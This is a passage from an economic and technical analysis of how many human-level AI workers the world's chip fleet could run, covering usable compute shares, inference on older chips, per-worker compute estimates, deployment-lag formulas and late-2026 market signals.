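A developer can pay for more compute before the whole economy reorganizes, so slow adoption by customers matters less for the first chips than for the last. At the $25,000 a year per H100-equivalent that Anthropic probably paid for Colossus 1, a tenth of the fleet would cost $83 billion to $105 billion a year, about equal to OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so customers for a much better product might supply the extra money within two or three quarters. The whole fleet would cost about $1 trillion a year at the same price, and a buyer that large would push the price far higher.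 Earning that much probably depends on hospitals, banks and governments changing how they work, which is where Amodei's guess of one to five years applies.

Capital is a similar constraint. Anthropic still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, enough to rent a tenth of the fleet for more than a year. But if the owners insisted on five-year contracts, those would cost more than $400 billion, and lenders would have to believe that the new AI would earn enough to repay them. The first deals would probably be short and expensive, and larger ones might take another six to twelve months to finance.

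Byrnes and his critics left out a route that needs much less capital. A cloud company could agree to run the new model on its own spare or less profitable chips, and it would then bear much of the risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of the gross profit. At the end of 2025, cloud companies were using up to about 5% of the world's compute to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their customers, and a new model could replace the old ones on those machines first.

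Some chips would be hard to get even at a high price. About 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and an American developer probably couldn't use it. Meta's recommendation systems run on roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents and help to sell more than $200 billion of advertising a year. If the systems accounted for just a tenth of those sales, each H100-equivalent would bring in about $24,000 a year, nearly the price of Colossus 1 per H100-equivalent. Meta would want much more than that to switch them off.

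More chips would also become available once rivals caught up, because anyone who owned hardware could then run an equivalent model without the first developer's permission. Epoch AI found that the best open model for hacking was six to seven months behind the closed ones, though the gap could be larger for human-level AI.

### What the developer's own chips are doing

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if a lab ran millions of copies of an AI researcher on the cluster that trained it, the lab would have nowhere to train the next model. People commonly assume that labs will use their clusters this way. By the article's guess, labs spend about 60% of their compute on customers, 30% on training and 10% on experiments. Running AI researchers would then compete for compute with the experiments those researchers need. The article argues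 that a lab should not run AI researchers if their ideas are no better than its staff's.

The evidence for 2025 shows a larger share of compute going to research than that. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research, and Anthropic used most of its compute for research. In 2024, OpenAI used less of its research compute for final training runs than for experiments. Finishing the first human-level model would therefore free only some of the research chips, and the lab would have to cancel other work to free the rest.

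How much a lab would lose by giving up research chips depends on how much its research would slow. Inference Magazine quotes a DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini program would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. If the same relationship holds in reverse, giving up half of the research chips would slow research by about 38%, and giving up nine-tenths would slow it by 80%. A lab might accept the smaller slowdown for a product worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it probably wouldn't accept the larger one with rivals close behind.

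Labs might even move chips in the opposite direction, from inference to research. Dylan Patel's interview discusses such a shift as AI gets better at improving AI. Human-level AI would make research still more attractive, because a lab could staff it with copies of its own model. Those copies would count as AI workers, but they would work for the lab, and their experiments would take chips away from customers elsewhere in the economy. In an early sign of this, OpenAI's researchers have been roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month.

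Objections of this kind weaken Byrnes's argument less than they weaken Stewart Hunter and Taylor's estimate, which assumes that all the training chips become available. A developer that can rent a tenth of the world's chips doesn't need to stop its research to run the new model. But renting takes months, and until then the developer has to choose between the two.

The other half of the chips serve customers of the present models. If the new model needs about as much computing per request, the developer could move these customers to it without cutting anyone off. But a human-level model might need ten times as much, and the same chips could then serve only a tenth as many requests. Most of OpenAI's roughly one billion users don't need a human-level worker to answer a simple question, so OpenAI would probably keep a smaller, cheaper model running for them. Business customers who pay more would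 get the new model first. Anthropic's April usage limits suggest that a lab short of chips will ration service even to paying customers, but not that it would drop most of them.

### Running a very large model on older chips

A chip works quickly only on data in its own memory. If a model's weights don't fit on one chip, the operator must spread them over several, which must exchange data for every token. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory capacity of Nvidia's recent chips.

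| Chip | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 180 GB | 8 TB per second |

Eight H100s make up a standard server, with 640 gigabytes in all. That is too little for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and came out in 2024. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, it needs about 1,053 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 30% more than the 810 gigabytes of the weights alone. The remainder is working space. The same rule gives the memory for any model:

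memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight × 1.3

Nobody knows how big the first human-level model will be. Suppose it has four trillion weights, four times as many as Kimi K2.6. Operators can store each weight in fewer bytes, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table compares H100 servers with a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which has about 12,960 gigabytes of memory.

| Bytes per weight | Memory needed | H100 servers | Blackwell racks |
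|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,400 GB | 17 | 1 |
| 1 | 5,200 GB | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 GB | 5 | 1 |

At one byte per weight, the model fits on nine H100 servers, which also have 72 chips. After loading the weights, the nine servers have 1,760 gigabytes left to store users' conversations, while the rack has 8,960. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up a little over 4 gigabytes, so the servers could hold about 400 of them and the rack about 2,000. A larger model would probably store more per token, which would reduce both numbers. SemiAnalysis found that long agent conversations already strain the memory of current chips and force operators to move stored text to slower memory.

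Speed is a bigger problem, because the chips reread the weights for every token. The rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so it takes 7 milliseconds to read 4,000 gigabytes of weights and can give each user at most about 144 tokens a second. The nine H100 servers together read 241 terabytes a second, so they would take 17 milliseconds if all 72 chips could work on the same token at once.

They can't do that efficiently, because chips in the same H100 server exchange data at about 900 gigabytes a second, but chips in different servers usually manage only about 50. All 72 chips in the rack, by contrast, have fast links to one another. The usual solution for older servers is to give each one a ninth of the model's layers and pass each token from one server to the next. Each server takes 17 milliseconds to read its part, so a token takes about 149 milliseconds to get through all nine, and each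 user gets at most 7 tokens a second.

The servers stay busy in the meantime because eight other groups of users are at other points along the chain. Total output per chip is only about 2.4 times lower than on the rack for groups of the same size, although the older servers have room for fewer conversations. But each worker is about 20 times slower. Epoch AI estimates that chips reach around 30% of their advertised memory speed in practice, which leaves about 43 tokens a second on the rack and 2 on the H100s. Davidson has used 10 tokens a second as a rough equivalent of the speed of human thought. An AI worker on H100s would therefore be too slow for a conversation but could do work that nobody needs until the next day.

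This calculation underestimates old chips, because it assumes they read every weight for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they read less when few people share the machine. Better software also helps. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a model with 744 billion weights that generated up to 500 tokens a second for each user on one server of eight B200s. At one byte per weight, that model wouldn't fit on an H100 server. The H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, generated up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 when running a smaller Llama model, although it does arithmetic no faster.

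Old chips are a small part of the fleet because the fleet has grown so fast. Non-Blackwell chips bought by the end of 2025 come to about 12 million H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what companies will probably have bought by the end of 2026. Many of these non-Blackwell chips are Google's recent TPUs.

Older chips make up a smaller share of the capacity for running agents than of H100-equivalents. On the index in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. If owners scrapped nothing, the chips from before that year made up 38% (1/2.6) of the H100-equivalents at the end of it, but only 22% (1/4.6) of the capacity for agents. Each new H100-equivalent therefore added about as much capacity for agents as 2.2 old ones provided. Even if the new model couldn't run on any of the older chips,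 the developer would lose less than a quarter of the potential output.

Engineers also have to adapt a model's software to each manufacturer's chips. About three-quarters of Google's computing power is in TPUs, and a lab that had only used Nvidia chips couldn't switch to them immediately. But Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and in July it ordered 2 gigawatts of AMD chips.

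### Low, middle and high values

The estimates below are for the fleet at the end of 2026 and allow about six months for the switch. The percentages are judgments based on the evidence above. They start from the 15% of the fleet that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have.

| Share of the world's fleet | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the developers already control | 15% | 15% | 45% |
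| Part of those that switches to human-level AI | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| Chips rented by outbidding others | 0% | 5% | 8% |
| Chips on which cloud companies run the new AI themselves | 0% | 5% | 8% |
| **Usable share (u)** | **5%** | **20%** | **50%** |
| H100-equivalents | 1.7–2.1 million | 7–8 million | 17–21 million |

In the low case, the developer gets no outside chips, perhaps because a government restricts where the model can run. The developer moves a fifth of its research chips and half of its customer chips to the new model. This could happen if rivals were close behind and the developer put research first.

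In the middle case, the developer switches half of its research chips and four-fifths of the chips that serve customers to the new model. It also rents 5% of the world's fleet for $41 billion to $52 billion a year at the Colossus price, an amount one leading lab could afford. Cloud companies run the model on another 5% of the fleet, about as much as they were using for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at the end of 2025. If Google built the AI instead, it could reach 12% of the fleet just by switching half of the chips it owns.

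In the high case, all five leading labs reach human-level AI within a few months of each other and move three-quarters of their chips to it. Outside chips supply the remaining 16%. Taking over much more than half of the fleet in six months seems unlikely, because the rest includes chips in China, chips that run Meta's and Google's advertising systems, chips rented to tenants on long contracts, and old hardware that would run a large model slowly.

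A later threshold date would raise these values. If OpenAI and Anthropic each controlled a quarter of the fleet by 2028, as Dylan Patel's forecast implies, the middle case would be about 26% under the same assumptions.

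## How many AI workers the capacity could run, and how long a shortfall would last

If the first human-level AI arrived at the end of 2026, its developer could probably run it on 7 to 8 million H100-equivalents within six months. That could mean a million AI workers or a hundred million, depending on c, the number of H100-equivalents each worker uses. Nobody can measure c for a model that doesn't exist yet, so analysts have estimated it by calculating how many copies of a model could run on the cluster that trained it, by counting the tokens a worker gets through in a day, and by comparing chips with the human brain.

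### Reusing the training cluster

Davidson applied the cluster method to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He assumed the model had half a trillion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text over 115 days. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so GPT-4 would need a trillion operations per token. Training takes about three times as many per token, because it also involves working backward through the model to adjust the weights. Training GPT-4 would therefore have taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total, or 3 × 10¹⁸ per second. Once training ended, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

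The number of weights cancels out of this calculation, because a bigger model takes more arithmetic to run but also needs a bigger cluster to train:

tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds

The number of copies depends on how much text the developer used and how quickly the cluster processed it. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, which gives 3 million copies for the next model and 30 million for the one after.

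In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more optimistic estimate of perhaps 100 million human equivalents. He assumed that running costs would stay flat while clusters grew, because GPT-4 cost less per token than GPT-3 had at its release. Amodei wrote the same year that the cluster used to train a very capable model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives at least tens of millions of human equivalents.

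Davidson's method assumes that the chips do arithmetic at full speed, which they rarely do when writing text. Kimi K2.6 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can do 720 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, enough for 11 million tokens. Epoch AI's corrected estimate for such a rack is 400,000 tokens a second with 8,000-token requests, or 28 times fewer. Part of the gap is because the rack reads eight tokens for every one it writes, and much of the rest is because the chips wait for data from memory. With 128,000-token requests, the average Blackwell rack would write only about 10,000 tokens a second, roughly a thousand times fewer than its arithmetic speed would allow.

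The cluster method also assumes that an AI worker needs no more tokens than a person does. Later estimates have tested that assumption.

### Counting tokens

Epoch AI's estimate from the fall of 2025, for OpenAI and its model GPT-5, is the most detailed. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used roughly 44% of them, or 480,000, to serve customers. Epoch AI assumed that these chips ran at between 5% and 30% of their peak speed, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably took 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could generate between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

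Usage figures gave a similar estimate. ChatGPT was generating about 4 billion messages a day. If each averaged 4,000 tokens and business customers added a quarter to the total, GPT-5 was generating about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to estimate 19 trillion.

The estimate then converts tokens into workers using the speed of human thought. People think in words at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if one GPT-5 token is worth as much as one token of human thought.

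To check this, Epoch AI used tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support 2.4 million to 24 million AI workers. The combined median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

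The interval is wide because the value of a token varies with the job. Measured in tokens, GPT-5 does far less thinking than a person to translate a document, but far more to fix a bug. The estimate also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. OpenAI couldn't have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 failed at no matter how many chips it had.

Epoch AI later estimated that by December 2025 OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve customers. At the same c, that capacity would support about 13 million workers at GPT-5's level.

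Two smaller estimates start from other evidence. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, works from prices. In METR's tests, about $80 of AI usage did the work of 13 hours of expert labor, or about $6 an hour. An H100 rented for $12 an hour on Amazon's cloud, so an hour of expert work took half an hour on an H100. The $12 price is the weak point, because buyers were paying $1.30 to $1.60 an hour in August 2025, and at that rate $6 would buy about four hours. Some of the $6 was the AI company's profit margin, so the true figure is probably between half an hour and four hours.

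01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) bases its estimate on how fast AI writes. It assumes an AI employee writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, as the best coding agents do. A server with eight H200 chips can write about 3,000 tokens a second, which 01.me halves to leave room for busy periods, so each server can run 15 employees at a time. Each employee writes 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour shift. That is 12 times the token count of a person's thinking, but well within the range from METR's tests.

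### Comparing chips with the brain

The third approach uses estimates of how much computing a brain does, rather than tokens. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain, given the right software. Other estimates range from a tenth of that to several times as much.

OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second. Dividing by 10¹⁵ gives a little over 100,000 brains, about 60 to 70 times fewer than the 7 million workers from counting tokens. (Epoch AI describes the gap as roughly 500-fold, which doesn't match its own two totals.)

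Some of this gap comes from how the two methods count hours. A brain equivalent that runs 24 hours a day can cover three eight-hour shifts, so the chips would match about 350,000 full-time employees. That is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

The rest reflects a real difference in the amount of computing. A brain does about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in eight hours, while GPT-5 needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁸ to write the tokens for a day of software tasks. A brain also sees, moves a body and remembers what happened last week, and a language model may not need much of that to do office work. But the tasks AI still fails at may be the ones where the brain's extra computing helps. If so, the token method is about right for the easy part of a job but underestimates the computing needed for the rest.

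This table puts the estimates on a common basis, with AI workers taking turns on the same chips around the clock except where noted.

| Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents per AI worker |
|---|---|
| Training-cluster reuse (GPT-4, chips at full speed) | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 tokens at human thinking speed | 0.006 |
| GPT-5 tokens used on METR's software tasks | 0.02–0.2 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 0.07 |
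| Price of AI work compared with the price of an H100 | 0.17 |
| Speed of a coding agent | 0.18 |
| Brain equivalence, three shifts | 1.4 |
| Brain equivalence, one brain per worker all day | 4.8 |

The three estimates between 0.07 and 0.18 agree well, but they all describe models from 2025 and early 2026 doing work those models could do.

### What longer thinking would cost

Current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and longer reasoning often improves their answers. Aschenbrenner estimated a person's inner monologue at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times as many on METR tasks that take a person about an hour. If the first human-level AI manages harder tasks by using ten times as many tokens as GPT-5, the same chips will run a tenth as many workers.

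Longer thinking also increases the compute needed for each token, because the requests get longer. Epoch AI's figures for the world's Blackwell chips, about 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, show how the two effects combine. The table assumes the chips run Kimi K2.6, which is about as capable as GPT-5.

| Tokens written per workday | H100-equivalents per worker, 25,000-token requests | H100-equivalents per worker, 128,000-token requests |
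|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thinking speed) | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 800,000 (METR tasks, low end) | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 2.9 million (100 tokens a second) | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 8 million (METR tasks, high end) | 0.12 | 1.5 |

The need per worker varies about 400-fold in this table for the same model. The right-hand column is probably too high for agents, whose requests repeat much of the same text. All the figures are too low if the chips sit idle part of the day. Apple's $300 daily limit would buy about 5 million tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so some engineers may already be using as many tokens as the lower rows assume.

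A human-level model could easily need 100 times as much computing per worker as GPT-5. It would if it used ten times as many tokens and each token took ten times as much computing, because the model is larger and its requests longer. Davidson gives a reason to expect something like this at first. Developers can make up for less training by using more computing when the model runs, so the first AI that can do every task will probably do some of them by brute force, using an enormous amount of computing per task. Later versions will need less, but the threshold date is by definition the date of the first version, which needs the most.

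The capacity an AI worker needs will also depend on its job. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, the best agent in early 2026 succeeded on 72.7% of tasks, about the same as people. According to 01.me, such agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person, and the later steps can take three times as long as the early ones. The extra steps need more chip time, but the slower ones may not, because the chips can serve other users while a screen loads. An AI bookkeeper working in old accounting software would therefore probably need more capacity than an AI programmer.

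### A worked example

Between 33 and 42 million H100-equivalents will probably be running at the end of 2026. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold during 2027, it will reach between 83 and 105 million by the end of the year. If the first human-level AI arrives then, it could run on about 19 million H100-equivalents, assuming the midpoint of 94 million and the middle usable share of 20%.

A more generous calculation starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, which should all have been running by March 2026. If that fleet grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured at the start of 2026, it would reach about 160 million by the end of 2027. If half of it were usable, the new model would have 80 million.

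The next table divides both totals by four values of c, which correspond to about 15, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15 workers per H100-equivalent. The cost column uses two prices per H100-equivalent, the $16,000 that OpenAI paid in 2025 and the $25,000 that Anthropic probably paid for Colossus 1.

| H100-equivalents per worker | Chip cost per worker per year | Workers on 19 million | Workers on 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
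| 0.07 (Epoch AI's median) | $1,100–$1,700 | 270 million | 1.2 billion |
| 1.2 (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | $19,000–$30,000 | 16 million | 67 million |
| 4.8 (brain equivalence) | $77,000–$120,000 | 4 million | 17 million |
| 6.9 (100 times Epoch AI's median) | $110,000–$170,000 | 2.7 million | 12 million |

In the top row there is no shortage, since even the smaller amount of hardware would support twice as many AI workers as the United States has full-time employees. In the bottom row, the same hardware would support about as many workers as a large city has, and each AI worker would cost about as much as a software engineer.

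That cost affects how much capacity customers would want. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of software work cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. If the first human-level model cost 100 times as much, the same hour would cost $100 to $1,000, and employers would use it only for work that was very valuable, urgent or beyond their own staff's abilities. A hundred million such workers at $110,000 a year would cost $11 trillion, roughly a fifth of everything the world's workers earn. So when c is high, a target of 100 million workers is a better guide to how many could eventually be useful than to how many customers would pay for at first. Demand would grow as the cost fell.

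### How long a shortfall would last

When the hardware can't support enough workers at the threshold date, the number grows as companies install more chips and as each chip supports more workers. Let W₀ be the number of workers at the threshold date, g the yearly growth of the fleet, and e the yearly gain in inference efficiency, meaning how many times more workers each H100-equivalent can support after a year. If the usable share stays the same,

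workers after t years = W₀ × (g × e)ᵗ

Setting this equal to a target N and taking logarithms gives the deployment lag:

L = ln(N / W₀) ÷ (ln g + ln e)

If the target is 100 million workers and the model needs 100 times Epoch AI's median, the generous inputs give a W₀ of 12 million and a g of 3.3. The fleet then has to grow about 8.5-fold, which takes 1.8 years if efficiency doesn't improve and 0.9 years if it triples every year. On the more recent inputs, W₀ is 2.7 million and g is 2.5, so the lag is 3.9 years without efficiency gains and 1.8 years with tripling. Slower growth and a smaller usable share roughly double the lag.

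The value of e is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. caseymilkweed cites a fall from $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years for models of GPT-4's quality, or about 20-fold a year. If the first human-level model became cheaper at even the slowest of these rates, 9-fold a year, the 3.9-year lag would shrink to 1.2 years.

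These price falls may be a poor guide to what would happen after the threshold date. They reflect cuts in profit margins as well as savings in computing, and many come from small models that match what a large one did a year or two earlier. A small model can copy a chatbot's answers to school-level questions fairly easily, but nobody knows whether it could copy a human-level worker as quickly.

Comparing two similar models gives a much lower number. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index about nine months later, and its tokens cost $4 per million compared with $10 for GPT-5, a 2.5-fold fall, or about 3.4-fold a year. But Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross profit, while Kimi's developer charges close to cost. If so, the cost of serving a million tokens fell only from about $5 to $4, or 1.3-fold a year. This estimate is based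 on only one pair of models and leaves out any change in how many tokens each model needs for a job.

The best recent measurement covers the hardware alone. Dividing the 4.6-fold growth that Li measured in the capacity to run agents by the 2.6-fold growth in H100-equivalents gives the yearly gain per H100-equivalent:

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8

This gain comes from better chips, so it would apply even to an unchanged model. It is a reasonable central value for e, and better software would add to it. The table gives the lag until the fleet can run 100 million AI workers, assuming it has 19 million usable H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and grows 2.5-fold a year.

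| H100-equivalents per worker | No efficiency gain | 1.8-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | none | none | none | none |
| 1.2 | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 4.8 | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 6.9 | 3.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |

01.me makes an argument that supports the column with no gain. It argues that developers will use all their efficiency gains through 2027 to make models more capable, because agents are only just good enough for the work, and that the price of an AI employee will start to fall sharply in 2028, when models clearly surpass people. The number of workers would then grow slowly at first and suddenly later. This is plausible for the years before the threshold date. Once a model can do most jobs, though, its developer can make much more money by making it cheaper, so some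 efficiency gains should go toward lowering its cost from then on.

A developer's usable share of the fleet would also grow, perhaps from a fifth to a half over two years, as contracts expire and new chips arrive. That is another factor of about 1.6 a year, which would cut the 2.4-year lag in the bottom row to about 1.8 years.

### Which input matters most

The formula gives the shift in the date caused by an error in each input. If the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.8-fold, the number of workers grows 4.5-fold a year, so a tenfold error in W₀ shifts the date by about a year and a half.

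| Input | Range | Ratio of high to low | Difference in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per worker | Epoch AI's 90% interval, 0.0016–1.2 | 750 | 4.4 years |
| Usable share | 5%–50% | 10 | 1.5 years |
| Fleet at the end of 2027 | 83–160 million | 1.9 | 0.4 years |

The computing needed per worker affects the estimate far more than anything else. Its real range is wider than the table shows, because Epoch AI's interval describes GPT-5 rather than a human-level model. The size of the chip fleet matters least, and analysts have already measured it most carefully, so a more precise count would help very little. One good measurement of how many tokens the best agents use to finish a week-long project would help a lot.

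The growth rates come next in importance. The 2.4-year lag would fall to 2.0 years if the fleet grew 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, or to 1.8 years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. If a worker needed only 0.07 of an H100-equivalent, there would be no shortfall and neither change would matter.

The target number of workers matters as much as the usable share. Raising it from 100 million to 1 billion, about the number of people who do knowledge work worldwide, adds 1.5 years to any lag at 4.5-fold annual growth. In the top row of the table, where 270 million workers could start within months, reaching a billion would take about 10 months.

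### Small beside the workforce, large in AI research

By several of these estimates, the AI workforce would still have been small. caseymilkweed counted 4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia at the end of 2024, enough to run 8 million workers if the chips did nothing else. That is less than 1% of the world's knowledge workers, so even an AI that could do all white-collar work would barely have enlarged the workforce. 01.me estimated 6.8 million workers a year later, or 0.7%. Epoch AI noted that 7 million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but that the world's working population is about a hundred times larger. Even if OpenAI's AI could have done every job, OpenAI didn't have enough chips for it to cause explosive economic growth.

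The fleet has already outgrown those counts. At caseymilkweed's rate of half an H100 per worker, the 33 to 42 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026 could support 66 to 84 million AI workers, equal to 7% to 8% of knowledge workers. caseymilkweed had predicted 10% for 2026 and 100% for 2027, assuming that running costs would fall at least tenfold a year. Adding chips has been enough to get most of the way to 10%, even without lower running costs. Reaching 100% in 2027 would also require running costs to fall quickly, since the fleet will probably grow only 2.5-fold that year. 01.me forecasts a slower rise, to 62 million AI employees in 2028 and 1.4 billion in 2030. Its starting point is probably too low, because it assumes that the world had only 6 million H200s' worth of AI chips in early 2026, when about 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

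An AI workforce that is small relative to the whole economy could still be large in a field where few people work now, and a developer could concentrate its AI workers there instead of spreading them evenly. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI labs have about 10,000 employees, not all of whom do research. If each AI worker needs 6.9 H100-equivalents, the highest requirement above, matching all 10,000 people would take about 69,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over 1% of the 5 to 6 million that OpenAI will probably control at the end of 2026. Even the 100,000 AI workers in the brain-equivalence estimate would outnumber the labs' staff ten to one.

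Ten times as many AI researchers wouldn't make research ten times faster, because they would have to share chips with their experiments. But they could work on problems that need few large experiments. Reducing the computing power needed to run the model is partly such a problem, since engineers can test many changes on a single rack. The number of AI workers in the first months might therefore affect how long the lag lasts. If a few hundred thousand AI engineers raised the yearly efficiency gain from 1.8-fold to 9-fold, the wait for 100 million workers would fall from 2.4 years to 1.2 without extra data centers, in the case where each worker needs the most computing power.

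## What a spending slowdown or a collapse would do to the lag

When companies cut spending, they add fewer chips but keep the ones they already own. Most of those chips are new because the fleet has grown so fast.

Suppose a company starts the year with 10 chips and ends it with 33, the 3.3-fold growth that Epoch AI measured at the start of 2026. It bought 23 chips that year. If it buys another 23 the next year, its fleet grows 70%, to 56. The same purchase adds 41% the year after and 29% the year after that. If the fleet had been growing at the slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, flat purchases would add 60% in the first year. A slump therefore slows the fleet's growth much less in its first year than in its third.

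Few chips would wear out at the start of a slump, because most would be new. In a fleet that has been growing 3.3-fold a year, about 97% of chips are less than three years old. At 2.5-fold growth, about 94% are.

### Freezing purchases at the 2026 level

The worked example assumed that human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027. On its generous inputs, the fleet is about 49 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 34 million of them added that year. If companies add only the same number again in 2027, the fleet reaches 83 million instead of about 160 million. With the same slowdown on the more recent inputs, it grows from about 37.5 million to 61 million instead of 94 million.

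If each AI worker needs 6.9 H100-equivalents, the highest requirement in the example, and half of the fleet is usable, a fleet of 83 million H100-equivalents would run 6 million workers. Running 100 million would take a fleet of about 1.4 billion. At 34 million a year, companies would need 38 years to buy the rest, even if chips never wore out. If a chip lasts six years, the fleet would stop growing at about 204 million, enough for 15 million workers.

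Efficiency gains change this. If the number of workers each H100-equivalent can support triples every year, the wait is 2.0 years, compared with 0.9 years if purchases keep growing. The next table gives the lag until the fleet can run 100 million AI workers, using the more recent inputs, with a fifth of the fleet usable and efficiency rising 1.8-fold a year.

| H100-equivalents per worker | Fleet grows 2.5-fold a year | Purchases frozen at the 2026 level |
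|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | none | none |
| 1.2 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 4.8 | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 6.9 | 2.4 years | 5.0 years |

The freeze roughly doubles the lag in every case that has a lag. In the top row, even the smaller fleet could run more than 170 million workers.

The last column is too optimistic in one respect. The 1.8-fold gain comes from new chips that are better than the old ones, so a fleet that adds fewer new chips improves more slowly. Tracking each year's purchases separately raises the 5.0 years to about 6.4.

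In another respect, the 5.0-year estimate is too pessimistic, because it leaves out any chips ordered after human-level AI arrives. Investors would presumably rush to order more, though most of the new capacity would take a year or two to build. If purchases stayed frozen for two years after the threshold date and the fleet then resumed growing 2.5-fold a year, the lag would fall from 5.0 years to 3.5.

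Flat spending would also slow the growth of computing power less than flat purchases of it would. OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt rose by about a third a year between 2023 and 2025. If a gigawatt keeps costing the same and its computing power keeps rising at that rate, companies that spent as much in 2027 as in 2026 would end the year with 69 million H100-equivalents, rather than the 61 million they would have if they bought the same amount of computing power as in 2026.

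### Warning signs in late 2026

AI shares fell sharply twice in a month. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, an index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2% during the day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Nvidia fell 9% and AMD 15%. Investors worried that the Democrats' victory would delay data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also tied the fall to voters' rejection of data centers.

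The damage was worst among neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow money to buy AI chips and rent them out. Both had lost at least half their market value since October 6. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

On December 4 the same chip index fell 6.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) linked OpenAI's flat revenue to a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Shares of Oracle, OpenAI's partner in Stargate, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

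Nvidia's shares lost almost 8% partly because the company was late with its quarterly report after finding a serious weakness in its financial controls. Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record on the same day, according to 每经网's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) ("AI shares sold off again"). That looks more like customers choosing Anthropic over OpenAI than giving up on AI.

A falling share price doesn't cancel an order, but it makes raising money for the next one more expensive. On December 7, Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital expenditure for 2027 to 2030 from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion because of construction limits and worse financing, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) ("Neocloud spending to be cut by 40%"). Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%.

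### What forecasters expect

Forecasters agree that spending will rise in 2027 but disagree about 2028. Their totals cover different companies, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the dollar amounts.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | $673 billion | up 25% | up 6% |
| Morgan Stanley, September | Data centers of the four largest hyperscalers | $917 billion | $1.47 trillion | $1.64 trillion |
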